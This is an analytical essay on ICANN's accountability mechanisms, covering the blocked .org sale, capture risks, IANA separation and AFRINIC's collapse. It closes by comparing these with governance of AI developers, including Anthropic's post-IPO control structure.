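On 13 November 2019 PIR announced that the Internet Society had agreed to sell it to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.13 billion. PIR would become a for-profit company and borrow $360 million to help pay for its own purchase. The Internet Society would get an endowment of about $1 billion.

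PIR's contract required ICANN's written consent to a change of control, and ICANN couldn't unreasonably withhold it. Clarivate, which then owned MarkMonitor, a registrar for large companies, said ICANN routinely gives this consent.

Ethos's website named only two people, its founder Erik Brooks and Nora Abusitta-Ouri, a former ICANN executive. On the day of the announcement, Domain Name Wire reported that Fadi Chehadé, a former chief executive of ICANN who had been Abusitta-Ouri's boss there, appeared to have registered ethoscapital.org on 7 May 2019. Chehadé and Brooks had both worked on another private equity firm's purchase of Donuts, a large registry company co-founded by PIR's chief executive. DomainGang's *Dot .ORGy* reported that PIR then confirmed that Chehadé's company was advising Ethos. After the sale failed, Ethos listed him as its co-chief executive.

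Chehadé registered the name less than eight weeks before ICANN removed the price cap on .org. This is weak evidence of inside information, because ICANN had already published its proposal to remove the cap. But the timing looked bad, and the connections explain why critics wanted someone other than ICANN to examine the deal.

By March 2020, 839 organisations and more than 25,000 people had signed a letter against the sale, according to an article on CircleID (2020). They feared higher fees and new enforcement rules that could be used to censor charities. Members of the US Congress, state charity regulators and ALAC, the committee for individual internet users, also raised concerns.

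The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticized the financing. It calculated that interest on the $360 million loan would cost $24 million a year, about two thirds of PIR's average annual profit. That comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because PIR had given the Internet Society more than $48 million in 2018 and would no longer have to support it. But PIR would also have to pay tax, satisfy its investors and repay or refinance the loan.

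The parties to the sale argued that it would serve the public interest. Sullivan (2020) wrote to ICANN on their behalf that it would secure the long-term growth of .org. To answer the critics, PIR and Ethos offered to add several commitments to the registry's contract:

- limits on price increases until June 2027
- a "Stewardship Council" that could veto changes to policies on free expression and the use of customers' data
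- a fund for the .org community, without a stated amount
- an annual report on whether PIR was keeping its commitments

### The Attorney General steps in

California's Attorney General, Xavier Becerra, sent ICANN a subpoena in January 2020. ICANN and PIR were already extending the deadline for a decision, and the investigation gave ICANN another reason to do so. After the extensions, ICANN's board was due to vote on 17 April.

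Becerra's letter, *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement*, is dated two days earlier. In it, Becerra (2020) urged ICANN to reject the sale and wrote that it "must exercise its authority to withhold approval". He cited California laws that let him investigate whether a non-profit is pursuing its stated purposes and make it comply with its articles of incorporation. ICANN's articles commit it to promoting the global public interest in the internet's operational stability. He argued that the sale would put that stability at risk because:

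- Ethos had no track record and had disclosed little about its investors or plans
- PIR might have to cut its operations if its income fell short of what it needed to repay the loan
- organisations that help in emergencies, such as the Red Cross, depended on .org
- the contract normally renewed automatically, so users would have little protection from a bad operator

He also asked why the Internet Society hadn't invited competing bids, and he criticised ICANN for removing the price cap despite thousands of objections. He ended by promising to take "whatever action necessary" to protect Californians and non-profits.

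The next day ICANN and PIR moved the deadline to 4 May. On 30 April ICANN's board refused consent. Its reasons, given in *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020), overlapped heavily with Becerra's. The directors objected to the debt, to Ethos's inexperience and to the loss of PIR's non-profit status. They also didn't want ICANN to become the body that enforced PIR's promises to its users. PIR's board would have approved the members of the Stewardship Council, so the owners might have captured the council meant to restrain them.

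### How much the letter mattered

The board wrote that the letter "does not alone determine or require this outcome". Some evidence supports this. ICANN had sent PIR three rounds of questions before the letter arrived, the last on 3 April. Pennsylvania, where PIR is incorporated, hadn't approved its conversion to a for-profit company and wasn't going to before ICANN's deadline. The directors had also heard months of public criticism, including at a forum they had arranged to hear it.

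The evidence that the letter changed the result is stronger, though circumstantial. The Register's *ICANN delays .org sell off after California's attorney general intervenes* (2020) reported that ICANN's staff had been pushing for approval. Before the letter, refusing was probably the riskier choice legally, because PIR could have sued ICANN for withholding consent unreasonably. Afterwards, the state could have sued if ICANN approved the sale. The letter also made a refusal easier to defend, and the board cited the continuing investigation as a reason why withholding consent was reasonable.

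Without the letter, the board would probably have approved the sale with stronger commitments from PIR. But Becerra's intervention depended on other people's work. Domain Incite's *ICANN's .org decision was NOT unanimous, and it was made in secret* gives the Electronic Frontier Foundation most of the credit for stopping the sale, through the Attorney General. ICANN's first chief executive and first chair had also written to Becerra, accusing ICANN of abandoning its principles.

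ICANN's formal accountability mechanisms contributed very little. The Empowered Community can veto budgets, plans and bylaw changes but not ICANN's consent to a sale. Namecheap, the registrar that was also fighting the removal of the price cap, had filed a reconsideration request that complained, among other things, that ICANN hadn't disclosed how it would judge the deal. The board denied the request in ICANN's *Consideration of BAMC's Recommendation on Reconsideration Request 20-1* (2020), almost three weeks after it had refused the sale. The useful internal tool was the consent clause in PIR's contract, which let ICANN block the sale by withholding its consent.

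Outside pressure also didn't make ICANN's decision much more transparent. ICANN announced that "the entire Board" stood by the refusal, but Domain Incite found that two directors had voted against it. A third had opposed only the part that let PIR apply again, and a fourth, who also sat on the Electronic Frontier Foundation's board, had abstained. The board had discussed alternative draft resolutions at an earlier briefing that ICANN's website didn't list, so it may have made its decision there.

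### A regulator that doesn't need standing

An attorney general has several advantages over the people who use ICANN's complaint procedures. He can demand documents, take the organisation to court and object before a decision takes effect, and he doesn't have to show that the decision harmed him. This kind of supervision applies to non-profits generally, and attorneys general later used it in dealing with the AI developer OpenAI.

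The 2016 transition left this power in place because ICANN remained a California corporation after the federal government gave up its contract. *California Law Is No Impediment to Holding ICANN Accountable*, a guest post for the Internet Governance Project, argued that ICANN is still legally a non-profit bound by the state's law, despite its unusual global role. In January 2020 ICANN announced that it was "subject to regulation" by the Attorney General (ICANN 2020). Three months later the board was more guarded, writing in its resolution that he "asserts" authority over ICANN. Because of the refusal, no court had to decide how far that authority went.

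Murphy (2020) reported that Ethos called the refusal a "dangerous precedent". An April article on CircleID (2020) warned that Becerra could become ICANN's "Supreme Court" and that companies would lobby him whenever they disliked a pending decision. ICANN's stated purpose is broad enough that an attorney general could find a public-interest argument against almost anything it does. But if the board had approved the sale, Becerra could have overturned the decision only by persuading a judge that the board had broken the law.

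He also didn't know the industry very well. His letter put the loan at $300 million and called .org the world's second-largest registry, while ICANN put the loan at $360 million and ranked .org third among generic domains. ICANN also complained that he had overlooked PIR's latest commitments. These mistakes don't undermine his main argument, but they are a reason to leave the final decision to a court or a better-informed body.

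A more serious weakness is that an attorney general chooses which cases to take. An elected official responsible for a whole state won't examine every contract ICANN signs, and people outside California can't vote for him. He is also most likely to step in when a charity's assets are at stake. Domain Name Wire reported that Ethos later gained control of Donuts, which was already a for-profit company. In a letter asking ICANN to look closely at that deal, Stoltz (2021) quoted Becerra's complaint that little was known about Ethos, and added that ICANN had approved Donuts' earlier takeover of Afilias without public input. Becerra's argument about losing a non-profit registry wouldn't have helped in either case.

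### The promise not to sue

Courts are open to more people than an attorney general's office is, but applicants for new top-level domains have to give up most of their access to court. They agree not to sue ICANN over their applications and to use its internal procedures instead.

California law voids contracts that release a party from responsibility for its own fraud, deliberate harm or lawbreaking. According to Domain Mondo (2016), that law was central to the lawsuit over .africa, in which a federal judge temporarily barred ICANN from assigning the domain because of doubts about the applicant's promise not to sue ICANN. A later appeal favoured ICANN. Ruby Glen, a Donuts subsidiary that had applied for .web, sued in 2016 to stop its auction. A federal court dismissed the case because of the promise, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2018. It reasoned that Ruby Glen could still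 use independent review, so the promise was more like an agreement to arbitrate than a release from all responsibility.

That reasoning depends on how good independent review is. A court can order a losing defendant to act, but ICANN's panels can only recommend action, so an applicant who gives up the right to sue also gives up the chance of a binding order. When the appeal court ruled, ICANN also hadn't created the standing panel that its bylaws had called for since 2013. There is a reasonable argument for some restriction on lawsuits, since any of the hundreds of disappointed applicants could otherwise hold up a domain by suing. But ICANN could restrict lawsuits and still let its panels order the remedies a court could.

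The promise doesn't bind people who never applied for a domain. In March 2025, for example, ICANN was asking a Los Angeles court to dismiss a suit by VerandaGlobal.com, a Florida company, and Bryan Tallman, a Californian (ICANN, 2025). Such people can still find it hard to identify a right that ICANN has violated, particularly if they have no contract with it.

Courts can also enforce the result of an independent review. Under California's arbitration law, a party can ask a judge to confirm the ruling as a court judgment, as Namecheap did in its price-cap case. But customers who pay more for .org names weren't parties, so they can't enforce the ruling even if Namecheap stops pursuing it. The judge also doesn't rehear the dispute or strengthen the panel's recommendations, which is why confirmation did little for Namecheap.

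### Moving the IANA work to another operator

Shull and colleagues wanted to replace the US government's IANA contract by putting its main terms into agreements with the service's customers. They thought this would make ICANN directly accountable to those customers for the quality of its work. They noted that customers had said they were very satisfied with the service in a 2013 survey, so poor performance wasn't the reason for change.

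For domain names, the community chose a more complicated arrangement. ICANN created an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), and signed a contract for PTI to do the naming work. ICANN therefore controls the supplier and is also its client. To make up for this, the bylaws require ICANN to enforce the contract, and the councils of the country-code managers (the ccNSO) and of the generic-domain community (the GNSO) can together block changes to its most important terms.

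The contract sets service targets, such as the speed and accuracy of changes to the root, and the Customer Standing Committee checks PTI's performance against them. Under the 2023 bylaws, the committee has two members from the generic-domain registries, two from the country-code registries and one non-voting liaison from PTI. It can also include a member representing registries of neither kind, and other ICANN groups can send liaisons. The registries use the service every day, so they should notice problems quickly.

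A larger team also reviews the service about every five years. The board convened the second review on 10 September 2023 (Samme-Nlar, *Approval of Second IANA Naming Function Review Team (IFR2) Final Report*), and the team finished its report on 7 July 2025 (ICANN, *IFR2 Team Documents*). A draft of ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review* (2025), which drew only eight public comments, described PTI as reliable and efficient and found "no areas of performance deficiency".

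*IANA Naming Function Review 2* (Heineman and Koch, 2025) summarises the team's four recommendations, which were modest. Two concerned the contract's rules on the digital signatures that protect DNS records. Another was that ICANN publish the contract as amended, or at least show clearly which lines had changed. Outsiders can hardly check whether a supplier is keeping to a contract without reading the current version.

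The fourth recommendation was to count the five years between reviews from the last team's final report instead of from the date that team first convened. This would move the deadline for the third review from September 2028 to July 2030. A long gap matters less here than for ICANN's accountability reviews, because the customer committee monitors the service between reviews.

### How the community could replace PTI

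If PTI performed badly, moving the work would take several steps under the bylaws:

1. The customer committee tries to get PTI to fix the problem. If that fails, it can refer the matter to the ccNSO and the GNSO.
2. These two groups consult the rest of the community. Their councils can then call a special review, if each approves it by a supermajority.
3. The review team can recommend starting a "separation process". A regular review can also recommend this. Both councils must approve by a supermajority, and then the board must approve.
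4. A new working group proposes what to do. It can recommend a tender, a reorganisation of PTI or no change at all. Its proposal needs the same approvals from the councils and the board.
5. If there is a tender, the working group runs it and chooses a winner. PTI is allowed to bid. The councils and the board must approve the choice.
6. ICANN signs a contract with the new operator and pays for the move. It can't raise registries' fees to cover the cost of the transition.

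A move that began with a complaint about service would therefore need at least four supermajority votes in each council and three approvals by the board. The Empowered Community could also reject the board's approval at each stage. Two thirds of the board can reject a proposal to start the process, hold a tender or appoint a new operator. The board must then take part in a public forum, but it doesn't have to change its decision.

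Nobody has started a separation process, and the service is good enough that there has been little reason to. The cost rule makes the threat of separation somewhat more credible, because registries wouldn't have to pay extra to leave a bad supplier. PTI is also a separate organisation with its own contract, which should make the work easier to hand over than if ICANN's staff did it directly.

But moving the function would take so many votes that a quick move would be almost impossible, and a potential rival has little reason to prepare for a tender that may never happen. In an emergency, the customer committee's pressure on PTI would probably help more than the threat of replacing it.

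The power is also much narrower than the one the US government gave up. US officials could have considered ICANN's general conduct when the contract came up for renewal, but the review teams may not examine ICANN's policies or its dealings with registries. If ICANN mishandled a dispute like the one over .web while PTI performed well, the community would have no grounds to move the work. A new operator would also work as ICANN's contractor, and ICANN would still decide which domains belonged in the root.

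The communities responsible for internet addresses and technical protocols kept their own contracts with ICANN after the transition, as Digital Watch's *CCWG accountability* (2016) explains. This puts them in a stronger position, because they can negotiate over renewal or look for another supplier. They have had no obvious reason to leave. A separate committee found that the address service met its targets in 2025 with only minor issues, according to CADE's *Review finds IANA numbering services met performance targets in 2025* (2026).

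## Who can capture ICANN, and by what routes

Vetoes, panels and reviews protect the public only if no single interest controls them or the board. Critics have accused registries, governments, lawyers and ICANN's own staff of having that control. The accusation is hard to check because a registry that gets a favourable decision may have steered ICANN, had the better argument, or held an old contract that left ICANN little choice. A fair test requires stating what evidence would count against capture as well as for it.

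| Route | How it might work | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | ICANN avoids upsetting the firms that fund it | ICANN raises their fees, or refuses them something valuable |
| People | Officials favour future employers, or participants hide whom they work for | Waiting periods between jobs, and full disclosure of clients |
| Procedure | An interested party writes the rules or picks the judges | Panels still rule against that party |
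| Governments | Governments use their advice to get results the bylaws don't allow | The board or a panel refuses them |
| Exhaustion | Only people with a paid reason to attend keep taking part | Poorly funded groups keep winning disputes |

### The firms that fund ICANN

ICANN took in $174.4 million in the year to June 2026, according to Domain Brief's *ICANN nimmt mehr ein und gibt für das gTLD-Programm 39 Millionen Dollar*. Registries paid 56% of it and registrars 39%. One registry and one registrar together paid 38%. The accounts don't name them, but they are almost certainly Verisign and GoDaddy, the largest registrar. *These eight companies account for more than half of ICANN’s revenue* (Murphy 2020) reported that Verisign and GoDaddy paid about 40% of ICANN's income in the 2020 financial year, and that eight companies out of 3,207 paid more than half. Verisign alone paid $49.7 million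 of the $150 million that ICANN received in the year to June 2023, according to Domain Incite's *After Verisign’s sluggish year, ICANN misses funding goal by $2 million*.

Fees on domain name purchases and renewals made up 69% of ICANN's operating income in the nine months to March 2026 (ICANN, 2026), so ICANN has a financial interest in a growing market. BTW Media's *ICANN's budget dependence on domain names* argues that the risk is subtler than buying votes, because the main source of money gradually supplies the "language, assumptions and administrative habits" of the whole organisation. This is plausible but hard to test, since almost any decision could be made to fit it.

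The facts don't fit very well with the more direct version of the theory, that ICANN depends too much on Verisign's fees to risk offending it. Verisign owes those fees under contract and can't withhold them while it runs .com. ICANN also had $212 million in its reserve fund in March 2026, enough to replace Verisign's payments for about four years at the 2023 level. ICANN raised registries' fees in January 2025 and planned to raise registrars' fees that July, according to its *FY26 Budget* (2025).

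Voting power in ICANN isn't proportional to funding. The generic registries and registrars pay far more than the regional address registries, but they make up only one of the two houses of the GNSO, which is one of the five groups in the Empowered Community. Their house picks one director. The regional address registries' group has a full vote in the Empowered Community and picks two directors.

Registrars have one formal power over ICANN. Its standard registrar contract allows increases in their variable fees only with approval from registrars that together pay two thirds of all registrar-level fees. A few large registrars could therefore block an increase that hundreds of small ones could not.

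Technology Policy Institute's *ICANN Should Move Toward Greater Private Sector Accountability* (2011) summarises a proposal by the economists Thomas Lenard and Lawrence White to let registries and registrars govern ICANN. They pointed out that similar coordinating bodies are nearly always governed by their users, and that ICANN was effectively a monopolist with an assured income and no outside body to answer to. As direct users, registries and registrars would at least notice waste and poor service. But established registries would also decide when to admit new competitors, and the people who buy domain names would have no vote on what they pay. Anyone who thinks ICANN should mainly serve those buyers would see this arrangement as capture, although Lenard and White call it accountability to users.

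### The .com contract

Verisign has more at stake in .com than any other company has in a single ICANN contract. It is the sole operator until 30 November 2030, according to Verisign's *Commitments and Contingencies*. The contract renews automatically unless Verisign commits a serious breach, so competitors don't get to offer a lower price.

ICANN shares responsibility for the price of .com domains with the US Commerce Department, which has its own agreement with Verisign. That agreement predates ICANN and remained in place after the 2016 transition. In 2012 the department froze the wholesale price at $7.85 a year. In 2018 it agreed to let Verisign raise the price by up to 7% in each of the last four years of every six-year period. ICANN added the same right to its own contract in an amendment dated 27 March 2020, according to a study of the increases by Afnic, the registry for .fr.

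Because of the pandemic, Verisign didn't raise the price in 2020. It then raised it by the full 7% every year from 2021 to 2024, according to the trade site webhosting.today, which brought the price to $10.26. Domain Name Wire's *VeriSign announces price increase* (2026) reports that the price will rise to $10.97 on 1 November 2026 and, by its calculation, could reach $13.42 by the end of the contract. Verisign's operating margin in 2025 was 68%.

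Critics of the 2020 amendment point to the $20 million that Verisign promised ICANN alongside it for work on DNS security. TurnCommerce's *Public Comment on the Proposed Renewal of the Registry Agreement for .Com* (2024) objects that ICANN then negotiated another $20 million for 2026 to 2030, and says no other company pays ICANN anything similar. TurnCommerce buys and sells large numbers of .com names, so it has its own reasons to want a lower price. Still, a regulator that accepts extra money from a company while letting it charge more gives people good reason to be suspicious.

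The 71-cent increase of November 2026 is worth about $110 million a year to Verisign, based on TurnCommerce's count of 157 million .com names. Verisign's extra payment to ICANN averages about $4 million a year, or roughly 2% of ICANN's income. If Verisign bought the amendment, it paid very little compared with what the increase is worth. ICANN's ordinary fee was 25 cents per name per year in 2023 and 2024, regardless of Verisign's price. A higher .com price therefore brings ICANN no more from that fee, and could bring it less if some buyers give up their names.

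A more mundane explanation is that ICANN didn't think the price was its job. It has long said that it isn't a price regulator and that it leaves such questions to the US government. But in November 2024, the government agency NTIA said that it "does not have authority to set .com domain prices" either. Its statement, which TipRanks' *NTIA announces renewal of cooperative agreement with Verisign* reproduces, announced that NTIA and Verisign had been "unable to agree" on how .com pricing should change, and that their agreement would renew automatically with its existing limits. ICANN therefore relies on a limit that the government says it can't change without Verisign's consent, which benefits Verisign even if it controls neither of them.

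ICANN's board also decided in registries' favor when it let Verisign keep .web and declined to bring back price caps on .org. These decisions are equally consistent with capture and with a general reluctance to regulate the market. A case where a large registry wanted ICANN to regulate more, for example to keep out a rival, would help separate the two explanations. The refusal of the .org sale went against a registry's wishes, but it followed a threat from the Attorney General, so it is weak evidence of independence.

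### Former colleagues and unnamed clients

People fairly often move between ICANN and the companies it deals with. Peter Dengate Thrush chaired the board when it approved the expansion of top-level domains in June 2011. Within weeks he became executive chairman of Top Level Domain Holdings, a company that planned to apply for many of the new domains. Akram Atallah, who had run ICANN's domains division, became chief executive of the registry company Donuts in 2018. Former ICANN executives also worked on the failed bid for .org.

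None of this proves that anyone made a decision in return for a job. The industry is small, and few people outside it understand the work, so a permanent ban on such moves would leave ICANN with much weaker candidates for its staff and board. After the Dengate Thrush case, the board adopted a rule that directors who approve an application for a domain must wait twelve months before taking a job with a company involved in it. The rule deals with directors who favour one applicant. It wouldn't have covered Dengate Thrush's own move, because he had voted for the whole programme before anyone had applied.

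Volunteers who write ICANN's policies can have undisclosed interests too. The GNSO requires participants in its policy work to declare whom they represent, but lawyers and consultants have been able to withhold a client's name if their professional duties require secrecy. In 2023 the GNSO Council considered new disclosure rules that kept a version of this exemption, and the registries and registrars voted them down because of it. The following year, ICANN sought public comment on a code of conduct for disclosure.

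The companies that people most often suspect of capturing ICANN were asking for more disclosure here. They had little to lose, since everyone knows whom a Verisign employee works for. The lawyers had a reasonable point that a client may legitimately need confidential advice, but giving such advice is different from helping to write a rule that binds other people. If three apparently independent members of a working group all have the same client, the group will look balanced when it isn't, and nobody reading its records can tell. A participant who can't name a client could still submit a public comment, which others can judge on its merits.

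### Who writes the rules and picks the judges

Two appointments in ICANN's independent review process create the appearance of a conflict of interest. Murphy reported in 2024 that Jones Day, the law firm that defends ICANN in these cases, would write the legal text of the revised procedural rules. David McAuley, a Verisign employee, chaired the committee that picked the standing panel of arbitrators while Verisign's plan to run .web was still in dispute.

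Procedural rules can decide a case before anyone argues it. A short deadline, a narrow right to documents or a strict page limit will usually hurt the claimant more than ICANN, because ICANN already has the records. The community and staff group decides what the rules should do, and the public can comment on the draft, so Jones Day can't draft whatever it likes. But a lawyer who regularly argues these cases will notice the effects of small wording changes that volunteers may miss. ICANN could remove the problem at modest cost by hiring drafters from a firm that has never acted for either side.

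The worry about the panel is weaker, because it would have been very difficult to rig a particular dispute through the committee. McAuley was one of seven members, who included government representatives from Iran and Nigeria, and the committee first assessed candidates without knowing their names. A claimant also chooses one of the three arbitrators in its case.

Rulings are better evidence of capture than appointments. Murphy writes that complainants had filed more than 20 independent reviews in 16 years and that ICANN's win-to-loss ratio was "not great", so ICANN evidently hadn't captured those panels. But they predate the standing panel, so their rulings don't show how the new arbitrators will decide cases. A long run of ICANN victories under the new panel and rules would be a reason to re-examine both appointments.

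### Governments

If no government formally objects to a piece of advice from the Governmental Advisory Committee, the board needs a 60% vote to reject it. The board has sixteen voting directors, so rejection takes ten votes, one more than a simple majority. The extra vote probably matters less than the board's duty, after a rejection, to try to find a solution that both sides can accept. In the dispute over .amazon, the search for a compromise took much of two years.

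The Governmental Advisory Committee cannot vote in the Empowered Community on challenges to board decisions based on its consensus advice. This stops governments from influencing a decision twice, first by advising the board and then by defending the result. The bylaws also bar national government officials from serving as directors.

Sophia Bekele, whose company lost the contest for .africa, sees that dispute as an example of capture. Her CircleID article, *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, alleges that ICANN advised the African Union to join the committee and use it to oppose her application. Charles Mok, a researcher who serves on ICANN's Nominating Committee and whom the article criticised, replied that ICANN's record on civil society is imperfect but that it had at least included civil society from the start. Bekele's allegation comes from one side of a long dispute, but the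 panel's finding against the board shows a problem regardless of who prompted the governments' advice.

Governments have been able to stop individual applications for top-level domains, at least for some years, but otherwise there is much less evidence that they control ICANN. Any one government can object to the Governmental Advisory Committee's advice and so remove its special weight, which makes it hard for a bloc to steer ICANN. After the 2022 invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains. Ukraine had a very strong moral claim and a lot of sympathy among other governments, but ICANN refused on the grounds that its mission didn't include sanctions.

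### Who can keep turning up

A large registry can pay people to follow ICANN policy full-time. A charity or a small domain owner has to find a volunteer willing to read long drafts and join calls at odd hours, often for several years. If the volunteers give up, the paid participants may write the policy unopposed.

ICANN spends a lot to prevent capture. In the nine months to March 2026, it spent $44 million, about 40% of its operating expenses, on what its accounts call "community and engagement", which includes public meetings and support for the community groups. It also pays for some participants to travel, which helps people who have no employer to cover the trip but makes some of ICANN's watchdogs dependent on its budget.

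Attendance figures don't show whether the money works. BTW Media points out that a few well-funded participants can dominate a discussion even as total attendance rises. It wants ICANN to report participation by region, type of stake and how often the same people return. Those figures would be useful, but reliable only if everyone had to disclose their clients.

Fatigue hurts more than one side. The registries, for example, were among those who wanted fewer reviews. Fatigue mostly favours the existing arrangement, which is usually good enough for a company whose contract renews automatically.

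### The stress tests, and the case that the safeguards worked

Before the transition, CCWG-Accountability tested its proposed reforms against imagined crises, which it called stress tests. For each crisis, it compared what the community could do under the old rules with what it could do under the new ones. Several concerned capture. In one, a group of stakeholders gained control of ICANN. In another, governments changed their committee's procedures so that a majority could issue advice over the minority's objections. In a third, someone used the complaint procedures so heavily that ICANN could no longer function.

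These were paper exercises, so they could show that a power existed but not that anyone would use it. They still led to changes. The scenario about majority voting is the reason the bylaws give special weight only to advice that no government formally opposes.

A few years after the transition, seven people who had worked on it compared some of the tests with real events. Drazek, in *ICANN’s Accountability & Transparency*, presents their conclusion that the reforms "appear to be working as intended". The events were:

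- the European Union's data protection law, which forced ICANN to stop requiring registrars to publish their customers' contact details
- the first replacement of the main cryptographic key that protects the root, which ICANN postponed by a year after engineers warned that some networks weren't ready
- the proposed sale of .org

On this account, no group has taken control because any challenge to the board needs a broad coalition, but the three groups out of five required are few enough that the board takes the threat seriously. Drazek and his co-authors say the threat of a community challenge "cast a long shadow" over the .org decision, although nobody made one. Drazek's job at Verisign is to promote the company's policy interests, but his co-authors included academics and country-code managers. One of them, Milton Mueller, had warned in 2014 that ICANN would want autonomy.

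They are right that no group has taken over the Empowered Community, but their argument about the board is less convincing. They infer from the absence of petitions that no group thought ICANN had broken its bylaws. ALAC has since brought two petitions, and in 2026 some of those who opposed the second one agreed that ICANN was in breach, so a group can evidently think ICANN is in breach and still not petition. In the .org case, the Attorney General's letter explains the board's caution better than a community power that nobody had ever used.

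Coalition thresholds stop a newcomer from seizing the community's powers, but they also protect anyone who already has influence over the board or staff, because critics need several groups to undo a decision. Open records help counter that influence only if they include the important conversations. The directors' 2016 discussion of .web became public only through a case that few people could have afforded to bring.

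On the evidence so far, no single group controls ICANN. Established registries, most clearly Verisign in .com, have a lasting advantage, but it comes mostly from contracts that renew and price limits that nobody feels responsible for changing.

### How AFRINIC came to a standstill

ICANN has avoided what happened to AFRINIC, the private non-profit registry in Mauritius that distributes internet address blocks across Africa. In 2021 AFRINIC accused Cloud Innovation, a company registered in the Seychelles, of using addresses in ways its rules didn't allow, and tried to take back more than six million of them. Cloud Innovation denied the accusation and sued. That July a court froze AFRINIC's bank accounts, and dozens more cases followed.

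By 2022 AFRINIC no longer had enough directors for a valid board meeting. Courts blocked attempts to fill the seats, and in September 2023 a judge put the organisation under a receiver. The receiver held an election in June 2025 but annulled it after a dispute over powers of attorney, which some people had used to vote on behalf of member companies. Cloud Innovation then called for AFRINIC to be wound up. A new election in September 2025 produced a board.

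Nobody has shown that one company controlled AFRINIC, and Cloud Innovation says it was defending its contractual rights. But a member with enough money and a plausible legal claim could help bring the organisation to a halt without controlling it, much as the third stress test described for ICANN.

Two features of ICANN that critics dislike would make this kind of capture harder. ICANN has no members with statutory rights, so nobody can collect members' proxies or, as a member, ask a court to dissolve it. Applicants for domains also promise not to sue, which prevents many lawsuits. Both features leave people with real grievances worse off, but AFRINIC's history is a reason to replace them with something fairer rather than simply remove them.

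The rules for regional registries did not help in the crisis because the existing policy, from 2001, covers how ICANN recognises a new registry but not what happens when one fails. The regional registries' policy council, the NRO NC, has been drafting a replacement that would add continuing duties, including safeguards against capture, and a way to withdraw recognition from a registry that breaks them. The council held a workshop on the feedback in November 2025 and was still working through open issues in May 2026 (NRO NC, 2026). The final text will go to ICANN and the regional registries for approval, so the registries will have a say in whether the policy that binds them takes effect.

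## AI developers that hold model weights

The companies that develop the strongest AI models mostly write their own rules and can change them alone, whereas the regional registries need ICANN's agreement to change the rules that bind them. A developer that holds a model's weights can make five kinds of decision that affect people outside the company.

| Decision | Who is affected outside | Can the developer undo it? |
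| --- | --- | --- |
| Releasing a model | Anyone its users might harm | Yes if it only sells access, no if it publishes the weights |
| Limiting a model to selected users | Firms and researchers left out | Yes, but they don't get the lost months back |
| Withdrawing a model | Customers who built products on it | Yes, if it keeps the weights |
| Securing the weights | Anyone a thief might harm | No, once somebody has copied them |
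| Halting or continuing training | Customers waiting for the model, and anyone a dangerous one might harm | A halt, yes; an accident, perhaps not |

A complaint procedure that starts after the event, as most of ICANN's do, is a poor check on publishing or losing model weights, because by then nobody can get them back. It works much better for decisions about access to a model or its withdrawal. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched a successor, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people protested. The protests worked as an informal appeal, but a single business with an unusual problem couldn't have reversed the decision that way.

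### A model for selected users

On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in a widely used index of model performance while only selected users had access to it, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis (October 2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*. For at least a few weeks, Google chose who could use the best model available by that measure.

Developers can have good reasons to limit who can use a model. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes how an Anthropic team checks each model before release for abilities that would help cyberattackers. The company may then delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. If a model is good at finding security flaws, it makes sense to let defenders use it first. But choosing which defenders get early access also gives some firms an advantage over their competitors.

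If a small security company had asked for Carbon and Google had refused, the company couldn't have sued for breach of contract, because it had no contract for the model. Charity law wouldn't have helped, because Google isn't a non-profit. The company could have complained to a competition authority, but it would probably have had to show that Google dominated a market, and any ruling would have come long after the model was out of date. An applicant who is refused a top-level domain has more options, even after promising not to sue.

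The refusal would also have harmed it less, because other developers sold models that were nearly as good, whereas a place in the root has no close substitute. The case for a right of appeal is strongest when one model is well ahead of the rest, or when several developers select the same few customers.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic became publicly traded on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes an unusual division of votes. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit.

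- The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.
- The seven co-founders together control one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.
- Employees, apart from the founders, vote on a few limited matters.
- Ordinary investors get one vote per share.

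Anthropic's board has seven seats, and the trust fills four of them. Issuing more ordinary shares doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1% of the vote. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the founders' votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders if most of the founders can't agree. Ordinary investors therefore decide very little unless the founders are divided or leave.

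The trustees serve one-year terms. They choose their own successors "in consultation with Anthropic", the company said when a new trustee joined in January 2026. The founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that this could preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trust's independence.

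By late October the trust had four members and a vacancy, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch. The members were Neil Shah, a global health expert and the trust's chair; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported Stubbs's in October. Half the trustees had therefore served for less than five months when the company went public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

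### A majority that lasted a few weeks

The trust's power over the board has been weaker in practice than on paper. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors were now a majority. In May one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned. His seat was still empty in late October, so the board had three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that, under the company's charter at the time, Anthropic's chief executive could normally break a tie.

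The trust lost its majority by leaving a seat unfilled. ICANN's standing panel likewise existed in the bylaws for eleven years before it had any members. An easy fix would be to set a deadline for filling seats and have someone else make the appointment if the trust misses it.

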